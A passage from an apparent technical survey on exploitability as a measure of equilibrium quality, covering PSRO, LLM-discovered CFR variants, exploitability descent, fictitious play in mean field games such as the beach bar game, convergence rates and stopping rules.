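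In larger games, Fan and Farina had to rely on matches. Their no-limit hold'em agent won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Slumbot over a million hands, which they don't consider a decisive win. Beating Slumbot is also weak evidence of low exploitability, because Slumbot is very easy to exploit.

### Growing a set of strategies

PSRO, short for policy-space response oracles, takes a different approach from training one policy against itself. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced it as a general method that covers several older algorithms. Each player begins with a small set of strategies, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

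1. Estimate the payoff of every combination of strategies in the current sets. The resulting table defines a small "restricted" game, in which choosing an action means choosing one of these strategies.
2. Solve the restricted game, which gives each player a mixture over their own set.
3. Train a best response to the other players' mixtures and add it to the set.

The rule for choosing the mixture in the second step determines the algorithm. Putting all the weight on the newest strategy gives simple best-response play, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Using an equilibrium of the restricted game gives the older double oracle method. Equal weights give a form of fictitious play.

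An equilibrium of the restricted game can be far from an equilibrium of the full game. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock and use the double oracle rule.

| Strategies in each set | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Largest gain inside the set | Largest gain in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 0 | 1, with paper |
| Rock, paper | Paper | 0 | 1, with scissors |
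| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | 0 |

The gain inside the set is zero in every round because the algorithm chooses the mixture to make it zero, so it gives no information about strategies not yet in the set. The gain in the full game stays at 1 in the second round, which shows that adding a strategy may not reduce exploitability. PSRO finishes after two additions in this small game, but it may need many rounds in larger games, and each round requires training a new policy.

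Researchers usually stop when the newly trained policies no longer improve on the current mixtures. If the third step finds exact best responses, the mixtures are then an equilibrium of the full game. If the policies come from reinforcement learning, better ones may exist that the training failed to find. Approximate attacks on poker and Go programs have the same weakness.

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, apply PSRO to games between an attacker and a defender of a computer network. They estimate each payoff in the restricted game from many simulator runs, which takes most of the computing time. Under an earlier bound, a player can gain at most twice the largest payoff error by deviating from an equilibrium of the estimated game. Lanier and colleagues show that an error in a player's payoff against an opponent's strategy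 matters only in proportion to how often the opponent plays that strategy. In three synthetic games, their bounds were four to six times tighter than the earlier one.

The result also shows which payoffs are worth simulating. Suppose the attacker and defender each have 20 policies and mix three of them in equilibrium. To check that neither can gain by switching to another policy in their set, we need the payoffs of all 20 attacker policies against the three defender policies in use, and of all 20 defender policies against the three attacker policies in use. That is 111 of the 400 pairs, since nine are in both groups, and errors in the other 289 can't affect either player's gain. But Lanier and colleagues define exploitability by a maximum over the policies in the two sets, so this check can't rule out a gain from an attack that nobody has trained.

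### Algorithms designed by language models

When researchers can compute exploitability exactly and quickly, they can use it to score algorithms automatically. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly edits a program using a language model and favours versions that score well. They used it to rewrite the update rules of CFR and the mixing rules of PSRO. A program's score was minus its average exploitability in four small games, after 1,000 rounds of CFR or 100 rounds of PSRO. They then tested the resulting algorithms on 14 other games.

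The best CFR program had the lowest exploitability in 15 of the 18 games, compared with seven versions designed by people. Some of its parts were useful mainly in the four training games. Removing the part that tracks fluctuations in regret raised typical exploitability about sevenfold in those games but by only 7% in the others. (These figures come from averages of logarithms over the middle half of the games.)

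Li and colleagues therefore reduced the program to three features:

- It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average strategy.
- It keeps only between a third and a half of a negative regret total from one round to the next, whereas CFR+ resets such totals to zero.
- It uses the latest regret as a forecast of the next one.

In the training games, the simplified program was typically about six times as exploitable as the original, but in the other games it was 24% less exploitable. This resembles what happened when poker researchers solved simplified games too exactly, except that here the algorithm had adapted to the games used for scoring. The 500-round delay also suits a 1,000-round contest, since a run that stopped before round 500 would have no average to report.

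The simplified mixing rule for PSRO also performed about 13% better in unseen games than the rule it came from. Li and colleagues proved no convergence guarantees and took the programs from a single run of the design process. They had to compute every score exactly, which limited them to games with fewer than 350,000 information sets.

In their later project on search programs, Li and colleagues used exploitability only for testing. The table shows the results when each program simulates 1,000 continuations before choosing an action.

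| Program | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em | Liar's dice (one die each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| Standard search | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| Search designed by language models | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| The same, with designed estimates of good moves and positions | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
| The same, also guessing hidden cards or dice from past play | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
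| CFR, 100 rounds | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

The new search method reduced exploitability by more than a third in Leduc hold'em, although nobody had selected it for low exploitability. Guessing the hidden cards from an opponent's actions increased exploitability again. Li and colleagues explain that such guesses help against the opponents met during development, but a best responder can deliberately mislead the program. Results varied widely between runs, and the average effect of the guesses over all settings was small. Even the best search program in Leduc hold'em was more than nine times as exploitable as the strategy produced by 100 rounds of CFR.

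### Exploitability descent

Training can also reduce exploitability directly. Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, propose a method for two-player zero-sum games that repeats two steps. It computes an exact best response to each player's policy, and then improves each policy against that best responder. At an information set s, the basic update is

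πₜ(s) = Π[πₜ₋₁(s) + αₜ · q(s)],

where q(s) lists the value of each action against the best responder, αₜ is the step size, and Π replaces the result with the nearest probability distribution.

In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to a player who mixes rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Against paper, the three moves earn −1, 0 and 1, so a step of size 0.1 changes the mix to (0.4, 0.25, 0.35) and lowers its exploitability from 0.25 to 0.1. The best response is now rock, and another step of the same size leads to (0.4, 0.35, 0.25). This step overshoots, making paper the best response again and raising exploitability to 0.15. The step size therefore has to shrink over time, and the guarantee applies to the best policy found so far, which the algorithm can easily identify because it computes a best response in every round.

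The exploitability of the best policy in T rounds is guaranteed to shrink in proportion to 1/√T only if the action values carry the same weights as in CFR. Without these weights, the bound on exploitability contains a term that doesn't shrink, and progress stalled in some experiments.

Fictitious play and CFR need to average all their past strategies, which is awkward for neural networks because averaging two networks' weights does not average their strategies. Exploitability descent improves a single policy, so one network is enough. In tests on Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, liar's dice and the card game Goofspiel, the version that stored its strategy in a table improved about as fast per round as fictitious play and CFR. In two of the games, a neural network reached lower exploitability than any of the table-based methods in the same number of rounds.

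The neural version of exploitability descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in Leduc hold'em after about 100,000 rounds, while NFSP had needed about a million. Lockhart and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't direct, because NFSP learns its best responses from sampled games and exploitability descent computes them exactly. Having to compute an exact best response in every round is also the method's main limitation. The neural version has no bound like the one above, because its strategy depends on its weights in a complicated way and gradient steps may end at a local optimum.

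### Three or more players

NashConv is convex in two-player zero-sum games, which helps methods minimise it, but this convexity is lost with three players, even if their payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from that of the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. Otherwise nobody pays.

If everyone chooses heads with probability p, each player earns 0 on average by symmetry. For p of at least 1/2, the best deviation is to choose heads every time, which gains

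2p(1 − p) − 2(1 − p)² = 2(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The first term is the chance that the other two differ, in which case the deviator wins 1. The second is the expected loss when both others choose tails. The gain is 0 at p = 1/2, rises to 0.25 at p = 3/4 and returns to 0 at p = 1. The objective is therefore not convex, since a convex function cannot rise and fall again between two zeros. It is not smooth either. The gain is symmetric about p = 1/2, and its slope jumps there from −2 to 2 as the best response switches from tails to heads.

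A search that starts on this line just below p = 3/4 heads towards p = 1/2, and one that starts just above heads towards p = 1. Both are equilibria here, but in other games a search can also settle at a local minimum where players could still gain by deviating. Any fast method will face some obstacle of this kind unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly.

Ganzfried's projected exploitability descent applies the same idea to any number of players and minimises the sum of their gains. Each player's strategy is a vector xᵢ that gives the probability of every sequence of that player's own actions. This makes payoffs linear in each player's vector when the others' are fixed. The update is

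xᵢ ← Π(xᵢ − αₜgᵢ), with gᵢ = Σⱼ ∇ₓᵢ[uⱼ(bⱼ, x₋ⱼ) − uⱼ(x)],

where bⱼ is player j's current best response and Π finds the nearest valid strategy. The sum runs over all the players, so each player changes strategy partly to reduce what the others could gain. In a two-player zero-sum game the terms uⱼ(x) cancel, and what remains is the direction that exploitability descent uses.

Ganzfried compared the method with fictitious play and CFR in three-player Kuhn poker over 20,000 rounds. With five cards, CFR did very well for several hundred rounds and then got much worse. The new method improved slowly and almost without interruption, ending with about the same largest gain as fictitious play and a lower sum of gains. With six cards, both older methods did better throughout. The best results came from running fictitious play for 1,000 rounds and then improving the best strategies it found by projected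 descent, which brought the largest gain below 0.0001.

These games are tiny, with 20 information sets per player in the five-card version. Ganzfried notes that three-player Leduc hold'em is too large for the method in its current form. In that game, the CFR program that Li and colleagues obtained from AlphaEvolve reached an exploitability below 0.001 in 1,000 rounds, although CFR has not been proven to converge to a Nash equilibrium with three players.

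Low exploitability is also a weaker guarantee with three players. In the heads-or-tails game, all heads and all tails are both equilibria, and each pays everyone 0. But a player who follows the first while the other two follow the second loses 2 every round. Each of the three plays a strategy from some exact equilibrium, but the resulting profile is not an equilibrium. A player who chooses heads with probability p loses 2(1 − p) on average if the others both play heads and 2p if they both play tails, so the best possible guarantee is −1, from choosing heads or tails with equal probability. In two-player zero-sum games, by contrast, players can take their strategies from different equilibria and still receive the value of the game.

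## The beach bar game: exploitability under fictitious play in a mean field game

The heads-or-tails game showed that a game with only three players can have several equilibria, and that a search can get stuck between them. Games with infinitely many players can be easier to solve if crowding makes a place less attractive. In *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020) proved that under this condition exploitability falls steadily in an idealised form of fictitious play, and they tested the method on the beach bar game.

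The beach is a ring of places, and one of them has a bar. Players want to be near the bar but away from crowds. At each step a player moves one place left, moves one place right or stays put, and a random disturbance sometimes pushes them one place further in either direction. The reward is

r(x, a, μ) = c(x) − |a|/|X| − log μ(x).

Here c(x) is larger the closer place x is to the bar, |a| is 1 for a move and 0 for staying, |X| is the number of places, and μ(x) is the share of the population at x. With 100 places, a move reduces the reward by 0.01. Halving the share of the population at a player's place always adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the reward, so players will move many places to reach a less crowded one.

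The survey by Laurière and colleagues includes a one-shot version, in which each player chooses where to put a towel. On a ring of three places, suppose the reward is −log μ(x) at the bar and −1 − log μ(x) at the other two places, where μ(x) is the share of the population at x. The reward grows without limit as a place empties, so in equilibrium the population uses all three places and the reward is the same at each. This requires μ(x) to be proportional to e^(−distance from the bar), which puts 57.6% of the population at the bar and 21.2% at each of the other places. Everyone then gets a reward of 0.55. If the population spreads evenly, the reward is 1.10 at the bar and 0.10 at the other places. The average is 0.43, so a player can gain 0.67 over the average by going to the bar.

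### Monotonicity and uniqueness

Perrin and colleagues assume that the reward splits into two parts, r(x, a, μ) = r̃(x, a) + r̄(x, μ). The first part depends on the player's own place and action, and the second on the place and the crowd. The game satisfies Lasry–Lions monotonicity if, for all distributions μ and μ′,

Σₓ (μ(x) − μ′(x)) (r̄(x, μ) − r̄(x, μ′)) ≤ 0.

Each term multiplies the change in a place's population by the change in its reward, so the condition means that when the population shifts, the places that gain people become less attractive on balance. In the three-place game, a shift from the equilibrium to an even spread moves people away from the bar, which makes the bar more rewarding and the other places less rewarding. The sum is −0.24.

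For the beach bar, r̄(x, μ) = −log μ(x), and each term of the sum is

(μ(x) − μ′(x)) (log μ′(x) − log μ(x)).

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the two factors have opposite signs whenever μ(x) and μ′(x) differ. Every term is then negative, and the sum is zero only if μ = μ′. Monotonicity with this extra property is called strict. The same argument works for any reward that falls as the number of people at the player's own place rises. (The beach bar also satisfies strong monotonicity, which ties the sum to the distance between μ and μ′.)

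Strict monotonicity allows at most one equilibrium distribution. To see why, suppose that π and π′ are both equilibrium policies and that they produce the distributions μₙ and μ′ₙ at each step n. Neither policy can gain by switching to the other, so

J(π, μ) − J(π′, μ) ≥ 0 and J(π′, μ′) − J(π, μ′) ≥ 0.

Add the two inequalities. The rewards r̃ for position and movement depend only on the player's own policy, so each policy's total appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. This leaves

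Σₙ Σₓ (μₙ(x) − μ′ₙ(x)) (r̄(x, μₙ) − r̄(x, μ′ₙ)) ≥ 0.

Monotonicity makes the sum at each step zero or negative, so every sum must be zero, and strictness then gives μₙ = μ′ₙ at every step. The proof doesn't show that the policies are equal, and two different policies can sometimes produce the same distribution. Without strictness, there may be many equilibrium distributions. For example, if rewards don't depend on the crowd, the sum is always zero, and if every place also gives the same reward, every distribution is an equilibrium.

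### Fictitious play round by round

The obvious way to look for the equilibrium is to compute a best response to the current crowd, let everyone adopt it, and repeat. On the beach this overshoots. If the bar is quiet, everyone goes there, and then it is the worst place to be. Fictitious play avoids the problem by responding to the average of all past crowds. It begins with some initial policy, such as moving at random, and each round has four steps:

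1. Compute a best response to the average crowd by backward induction. At the last step, the value of a place is its closeness to the bar minus the logarithm of the average crowd there. One step earlier, the player compares the three actions, averages over the disturbance and keeps the best. With 100 places, 15 moves, three actions and three possible disturbances, this takes only about 13,500 small calculations.
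2. Compute the crowd that would arise if everyone followed this best response, by moving the population forward one step at a time.
3. Average this crowd with all the earlier ones. In round j, the new crowd gets a weight of about 1/j.
4. Average the policies in the same way, but weight each one at every place by the share of its population there.

The weights in the last step are needed for the average policy to reproduce the average crowd. Suppose that under one policy 30% of the population reaches a certain place and always moves right from there, while under another 10% reaches it and always stays. Averaged over the two policies, 15% of the population is at this place and moves right, and 5% is there and stays, so the average policy must move right with probability 0.75. Equal weights would give 0.5 and a different crowd. CFR, the regret method behind Cepheus, weights its average strategy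 for the same reason.

With the right weights, the average policy π̄ produces exactly the average crowd μ̄. For the policy πⁱ of each round i,

μⁱₙ₊₁(y) = Σₓ Σₐ p(y | x, a) μⁱₙ(x) πⁱₙ(a | x).

Averaging both sides over the rounds gives the same equation for μ̄ and π̄. This works only because the movement probabilities p are the same in every round. If crowds slowed people down, p would depend on the crowd, and the average policy would generally not produce the average crowd.

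In the three-place game, fictitious play from an even spread begins as follows.

| Round | Average crowd (bar, left, right) | Exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 | Bar |
| 1 | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.258 | Left (tied with right) |
| 2 | 0.444, 0.444, 0.111 | 0.788 | Right |
| 3 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 | Bar |
| 4 | 0.467, 0.267, 0.267 | 0.235 | Bar |
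| 5 | 0.556, 0.222, 0.222 | 0.037 | Bar |

Each early round has so much weight that the average shifts sharply from place to place, and exploitability can rise. These shifts shrink as the weight of each new round falls, and the average settles down. The best responses themselves never come close to the equilibrium, because each one sends the whole population to a single place.

### The proof that exploitability falls as 1/t

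Perrin and colleagues analysed a continuous version of fictitious play, in which the average moves smoothly towards the current best response instead of in jumps. Let t be the learning time, which is separate from the steps n that players take on the beach. Write m for the average crowd at time t and b for the crowd that a best response to m would produce. Then, at every step n and place x,

dm/dt = (b − m)/t.

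The exploitability φ of the average policy π̄ is the best-response payoff against m minus the payoff of π̄ against m. The derivation below slightly rearranges the original proof and handles the two payoffs one at a time.

**The best-response payoff.** As m changes, this payoff changes in two ways: the rewards change, and the best response itself may change. The second effect vanishes to first order, because a small adjustment to an optimal policy makes almost no difference to its payoff. (This can fail at isolated moments when the best response switches, which doesn't affect the result.) Only the change in rewards is left, weighted by where the best responder goes:

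d/dt (best-response payoff) = Σₙ Σₓ bₙ(x) · d/dt r̄(x, mₙ).

**The payoff of the average policy.** This changes because the policy moves towards the best response and because the rewards change. With the rewards held fixed, the payoff is linear in the shares of the population that take each action at each place. These shares move towards those of the best response at rate 1/t, so the payoff closes its gap to the best-response payoff at the same rate. The gap is φ, which gives

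d/dt (payoff of π̄) = φ/t + Σₙ Σₓ mₙ(x) · d/dt r̄(x, mₙ).

**The difference.** Subtracting the second line from the first and replacing b − m by t · dm/dt gives

dφ/dt = −φ/t + t · Σₙ Σₓ (dmₙ(x)/dt) · (d/dt r̄(x, mₙ)).

**Monotonicity.** The double sum is the Lasry–Lions condition for two crowds that are very close together. To see this, apply the condition to the average crowds at times t and t + τ, divide by τ² and let τ shrink to zero. The sum is therefore never positive, so

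dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t.

The derivative of t · φ is φ + t · dφ/dt, which is at most zero by this inequality. So t · φ never rises above its value at t = 1, which gives φ(t) ≤ φ(1)/t. In the three-place game, where φ starts at 0.667, exploitability is at most 0.067 by time 10.

The third step of the proof uses separable rewards. Because of separability, a change in the crowd changes the reward at a place by the same amount for the best responder and for everyone else, whatever action they take, so the two sums combine into one that monotonicity bounds. If the penalty for moving were larger in a dense crowd, the reward changes would depend on the actions, and this step would fail. The proof also needs movement probabilities that don't depend on the crowd, both so that the average policy produces the average crowd and so that a fixed policy leads to the same places when the crowd changes, which the formula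 for the best-response payoff assumes.

In 1998, Harris proved the same 1/t rate for continuous fictitious play in two-player zero-sum games, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026). Perrin and colleagues extended their proof to games that never end and in which later rewards count for less, and to games with common noise, meaning random events that affect everyone at once. With common noise, players can react to what has happened so far, so the proof tracks the crowd separately for each possible history and applies monotonicity to each. *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games* (2023) adapts the argument to games with a crowd and one influential player, where the sum of their exploitabilities falls at the same rate.

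### The experiments

Perrin and colleagues ran ordinary fictitious play, which proceeds in separate rounds, and found best responses in two ways. The first method planned exactly by backward induction and calculated the crowd's distribution exactly. The second used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action at each place and time from many simulated walks, without knowing the movement probabilities. It also estimated the crowd's distribution from simulated walks.

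The main beach experiment had 100 places and 15 steps, and the population began evenly spread. With both exact planning and Q-learning, fictitious play quickly produced a crowd sharply peaked around the bar, with players moving away when it became too full. Exploitability fell at a rate of about 1/t with exact planning and more slowly with Q-learning. The slower decline is expected because each inaccurate best response enters the average and only later rounds can dilute it.

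They lengthened the game to 30 steps and added common noise by letting the bar close halfway through with probability 0.5. Players anticipated the possible closure, so the crowd near the bar thinned out before the decision. It then spread evenly along the beach if the bar closed and returned to the bar if it stayed open. In a harder game, the bar could close at any step in the first half, which gives 16 possible outcomes, and the crowd stayed more evenly spread throughout. Both versions of fictitious play converged in each game, and the one with exact planning converged faster.

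The researchers also tested a linear-quadratic game, in which players on a line of 100 positions are penalized for moving and for being far from the average position. The continuous form of this game has a known solution, which they could compare with their results. Two separate groups of players merged into one, as they should, and exploitability again fell at a rate close to 1/t with exact planning.

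The theorem does not explain that result, because the game violates all of its assumptions. The average position affects both how players move and the cost of their actions, and the game isn't monotone. If m and m′ are the average positions of two crowds, and the reward contains −(κ/2)(m − x)², the Lasry–Lions sum for this term is κ(m − m′)², which is positive whenever the averages differ. Players prefer to be near the crowd, so places that gain people become more attractive. The experiment is evidence that fictitious play can work when the theorem's assumptions fail, but it doesn't test the theorem itself.

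The largest experiment was a maze on a 100-by-100 grid. Players started near one corner and earned more the closer they came to the centre, minus half the logarithm of the share of players in their cell. This reward does meet the theorem's conditions. Perrin and colleagues report that their algorithms consistently learned near-optimal behaviour across their examples.

### Rates in discrete time

The experiments used discrete rounds, so the continuous-time theorem does not strictly cover them. For discrete fictitious play in monotone mean field games, Perrin and colleagues only conjectured a rate, t^(−1/2), which is slower than the 1/t they observed. They based it on Samuel Karlin's 1959 conjecture about two-player zero-sum matrix games.

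Rock-paper-scissors shows where such a rate could come from. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes how discrete fictitious play chooses one action once, the next three times, the next five times and so on. In continuous time, t · φ never increases, but in discrete time it can increase a little whenever the best response switches, because the players keep the old action for a fraction of a round too long. After 900 rounds, both players' average strategies have an exploitability of 20/900, or about 0.022, and exploitability falls roughly as 2/(3√t).

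Karlin's conjecture is false. In 2014, Daskalakis and Pan found games in which fictitious play is much slower, but only if an adversary breaks ties between equally good actions. Wang then constructed a game with ten actions per player in which exploitability shrinks only as t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first round. The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Fictitious play spends a long stretch in one copy before moving to the next, and the links cancel the progress made in the others, so each stretch adds to t · φ as if the game had just begun. After k stretches, about k³ rounds have passed and t · φ has grown to about k², so φ is about 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

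Fictitious play can converge even more slowly. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed games in which exploitability shrinks as t^(−1/k), one for every whole number k ≥ 2. Each game extends the previous one with an action that ends a long stretch of play and two groups of actions that reset the players' running totals so another stretch can begin. The researchers found the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and a computer has checked the proof. The table shows what the rates mean in practice.

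| Rate | Smallest game in the family with this rate | Extra rounds needed to cut exploitability tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/2) | 4 actions | 100 times as many |
| t^(−1/3) | 11 actions | 1,000 times as many |
| t^(−1/4) | 20 actions | 10,000 times as many |
| t^(−1/5) | 31 actions | 100,000 times as many |

With the 1/t rate of continuous time, ten times as many rounds would be enough. (For the rate t^(−1/3), Abernethy and colleagues also give a separate game with only seven actions.)

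These results also refute the mean field conjecture, because each of the games can also be read as a mean field game. In Wang's game, the payoff matrix A satisfies A = −Aᵀ, so the game is symmetric between the players, and both players make the same choice in every round. Now suppose that a population chooses among ten places, and that place x pays (Aμ)(x), the payoff of action x against the mixture μ. If the population starts at the place that corresponds to the game's opening action, fictitious play produces Wang's sequence of choices. The average payoff μᵀAμ is always zero, so exploitability is the largest entry of Aμ, which shrinks as t^(−1/3). The Lasry–Lions sum, (μ − μ′)ᵀA(μ − μ′), is also always zero, so the game is monotone. A rate of t^(−1/2) therefore can't hold for all monotone mean field games. The games by Abernethy and colleagues have the same symmetry, so no power of t gives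 a rate that holds for all monotone mean field games.

None of this applies to the beach bar, where monotonicity is strict. In the three-place game, exploitability under discrete fictitious play falls as 1/t. The best response is always the place whose average crowd is smallest relative to its equilibrium share. Once every place has been chosen, no place's total crowd over all rounds can exceed its equilibrium share by more than one round's worth of population, because fictitious play would have chosen a different place before then. The average crowd therefore differs from the equilibrium by at most a constant divided by t. Near the equilibrium, the rewards change smoothly with the crowd, so exploitability also shrinks as 1/t, and it is below 0.01 after 1,000 rounds. The same reasoning works for any number of places, but not directly for a game with many steps, where players choose whole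 paths and crowds on different paths overlap.

Proofs for games with many steps mostly rely on a potential, a single function of the population whose slope gives every player's reward. In the beach bar game, the potential is the total reward for position and movement plus the entropy of the crowd at each step. Bonnans, Lavigne and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games*, showed that fictitious play in games with a potential amounts to a standard optimisation method. Each best response maximises an approximation of the potential in which the crowd's effect is linear, and averaging moves the population a small step towards that response.

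For monotone games with a potential, Bonnans and colleagues proved that exploitability after k rounds is at most of order √(ln k / k) with ordinary averaging. The bound improves to order 1/√k if each new round gets a weight of 2/(k + 2) instead of 1/(k + 1), which makes recent rounds count for more. The theorem doesn't cover the beach bar game, because the theorem is for games in continuous time and space and assumes that the crowd's effect on rewards is bounded and changes gradually with the distribution. In the beach bar game, −log μ(x) grows without limit as a place empties.

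Faster rates are possible in some models. *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (2025) cites proofs of a rate of k^(−p) when each new round has weight p/(k + p), first for games with a potential and later for more general ones. Setting p = 1 gives ordinary fictitious play, with a rate of 1/k. Wang's game shows that such a rate can't hold for every monotone game. The best weights in these results depend on the curvature of the movement cost. The difference in rates is probably because a curved cost makes the best response change gradually with the crowd, while in a matrix game it jumps from one action to another.

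Other work proves convergence without a rate, or in other kinds of games. *Linear Programming Fictitious Play algorithm for Mean Field Games with optimal stopping* (2022) shows that exploitability tends to zero in games where players choose when to leave, and *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) gives similar results under Lasry–Lions monotonicity for games that also reward randomness. In *Learning controls in mean field games*, Meynard (2026) has players average movements. If half of the past best responses move left and half move right, the usual method sends half the population each way, whereas averaging the movements keeps everyone in the middle. Meynard proved that this version converges in games with a potential, even with common noise and without monotonicity. The result requires each player's cost to be convex in their own position and movement,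 so that the average of two paths is never worse than the two paths are on average.

### When to stop

Someone running fictitious play has to decide when the average is close enough to an equilibrium. Small changes in the average from one round to the next don't show this, because it moves by at most about 1/t in round t. A rule that stops when less than 0.1% of the population moves will stop by about round 1,000 in any game. In rock-paper-scissors, the average strategy moves by at most 0.0011 in round 900, but exploitability is still 0.022, twenty times larger. In the games by Abernethy and colleagues, this ratio grows over time because the steps shrink as 1/t and exploitability only as t^(−1/k).

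Exploitability is a better test, and with exact planning it takes almost no extra computation here. The next round of fictitious play begins by computing a best response to the average crowd, so we only need to evaluate the average policy against the same crowd and subtract its value from that of the best response. With Q-learning, the best response is approximate, so the difference is only a lower bound on exploitability.

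Because exploitability scales with the rewards, Perrin and colleagues compare it with a reference point such as the exploitability of the initial policy. But a score divided by that initial value depends on an arbitrary starting policy. They also reject an earlier measure that considers the possible gain from every place at every time, because it gives too much weight to places that almost nobody reaches, whereas φ averages over the paths that players actually take.

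The value function, which gives the best total reward obtainable from each place and time, offers a different test. Perrin and colleagues consider the simple method without averaging, in which round k computes a best response πₖ to the previous crowd μₖ₋₁, and πₖ then produces the new crowd μₖ. They argue that if the value functions Vₖ and Vₖ₊₁ of rounds k and k + 1 differ by less than ε everywhere, the exploitability of πₖ is at most ε. But they treat Vₖ as the value of πₖ against its own crowd μₖ, while the algorithm computes Vₖ against μₖ₋₁.

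A small example shows that the bound of ε is too low. Players choose once between two places, A and B, and the payoff at place x is −2ε(μ(x) − 1/2). If the previous crowd was evenly split, both payoffs are 0, and going to A is a best response. When everyone does so, the payoff is −ε at A and ε at B. Neither payoff has changed by more than ε, but a player at A can gain 2ε by switching to B.

A corrected bound holds when rewards are separable and movement doesn't depend on the crowd. Let N be the number of moves. The exploitability of πₖ is its best-response payoff against μₖ minus its own payoff against μₖ. Adding and subtracting the payoff of πₖ against μₖ₋₁, which is what Vₖ measures, splits this into two parts:

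- The change in the value function at the start of the game is at most ε.
- The loss that πₖ suffers because the crowd changed from μₖ₋₁ to μₖ is at most (2N − 1)ε. At every step, the value of a place is its crowd reward plus the best continuation. If the values and the continuations each change by at most ε, the crowd reward changes by at most 2ε. At the last step there is no continuation, so the limit is ε, and at the first step the crowd is fixed in advance and nothing changes.

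The total is at most 2Nε, so with 15 moves, a change of 0.001 in the value functions guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.03.

In this method, small changes between rounds do imply a near-equilibrium, although the guarantee weakens as the game gets longer. The method doesn't average over past rounds, so it can stop changing only if the crowd's best response reproduces the crowd. However, it often fails to converge. In Laurière and colleagues' experiments on crowds in a maze and in four connected rooms, it did not converge, while fictitious play did much better. Small changes don't give the same guarantee in fictitious play, where the value functions change little between rounds simply because the average crowd changes little.

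## A two-place congestion game: when low exploitability means closeness to equilibrium

Exploitability is a good test for when to stop fictitious play, but it measures reward, so a population may be far from the equilibrium even when its players have little to gain. A game in which players choose between two places shows what this depends on. Place 0 always gives a reward of 0, and place 1 gives a reward of −p, where p is the share of the population there. *Kullback-Leibler Mirror-Prox for Measure-Valued Variational Inequalities and Mean-Field Equilibria* (Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to show that its algorithm can slow down near an equilibrium.

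The only equilibrium is p = 0. At any other p, the average player earns p · (−p) = −p² and could earn 0 by going to place 0, so exploitability is p². The total variation distance from the equilibrium is p, the share of players who would have to move, so exploitability is the square of the distance. If 10% of the population is at place 1, exploitability is 0.01, and if 1% is there, it is 0.0001.

### The square-root bound

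In some games, exploitability can never be much smaller than the squared distance. As before, J(ν, μ) is the average reward from choosing places according to ν when the population is distributed as μ, so the exploitability of μ is

φ(μ) = max over ν of J(ν, μ) − J(μ, μ).

Lasry–Lions monotonicity, the condition behind the convergence proof for the beach bar, says that a certain sum is never positive. Strong monotonicity with constant α > 0 requires the sum to be at most −α · d(μ, ν)², where d is a distance between distributions. Written in terms of J, with the signs reversed, this is

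[J(ν, μ) − J(μ, μ)] + [J(μ, ν) − J(ν, ν)] ≥ α · d(μ, ν)².

The first bracket is a player's gain from switching from μ to ν when everyone else plays μ. The second is the gain from switching from ν to μ when everyone else plays ν.

Now let ν be an equilibrium μ*. Nobody can gain by leaving an equilibrium, so the second bracket is zero or negative. The first bracket is the gain from one particular deviation, so it is at most φ(μ). This leaves

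α · d(μ, μ*)² ≤ φ(μ), or d(μ, μ*) ≤ √(φ(μ)/α).

In the two-place game, the two brackets for shares p and q add up to (p − q)², so α = 1 and the bound becomes p² ≤ p². Since this holds with equality, no better general bound is possible.

Rescaling the rewards multiplies φ and α by the same factor and leaves the bound unchanged, so φ/α is easier to interpret than φ alone. If the distance cannot exceed 1, as with total variation, the bound is uninformative once φ reaches α.

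The relationship between exploitability and distance from the equilibrium depends on the reward at place 1. In the table, d is that distance.

| Reward at place 1 | Equilibrium share there | Exploitability | Distance when exploitability is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −p | 0 | d² | 0.01 |
| −0.1 − p | 0 | 0.1d + d² | 0.001 |
| 1/2 − p | 1/2 | 0.5d + d² | 0.0002 |
| −0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001d | 1 |

The first three games are strongly monotone with α = 1, so the bound gives 0.01 for each. The true distance is much smaller in the second game, where everyone at place 1 loses at least 0.1, and in the third, where moving a few players creates a difference in reward that affects half the population. The square root matters in the first game because place 1 is unused in equilibrium but gives the same reward as place 0. With finitely many places and rewards that change gradually with the crowd, exploitability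 in a strongly monotone game can shrink faster than the distance only when an unused place gives the same equilibrium reward as the places in use.

We can often calculate α from the reward formula without solving the game, whereas the constant in the error bound for matrix games is hard to calculate in advance. Suppose the reward at each of N places is −c times the share of the population there. Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues (2026), in *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games*, calculate that α is then 4c/N for total variation. With c = 1 and 100 places, α is 0.04, and an exploitability of 0.01 guarantees only that the distance to equilibrium is at most 0.5.

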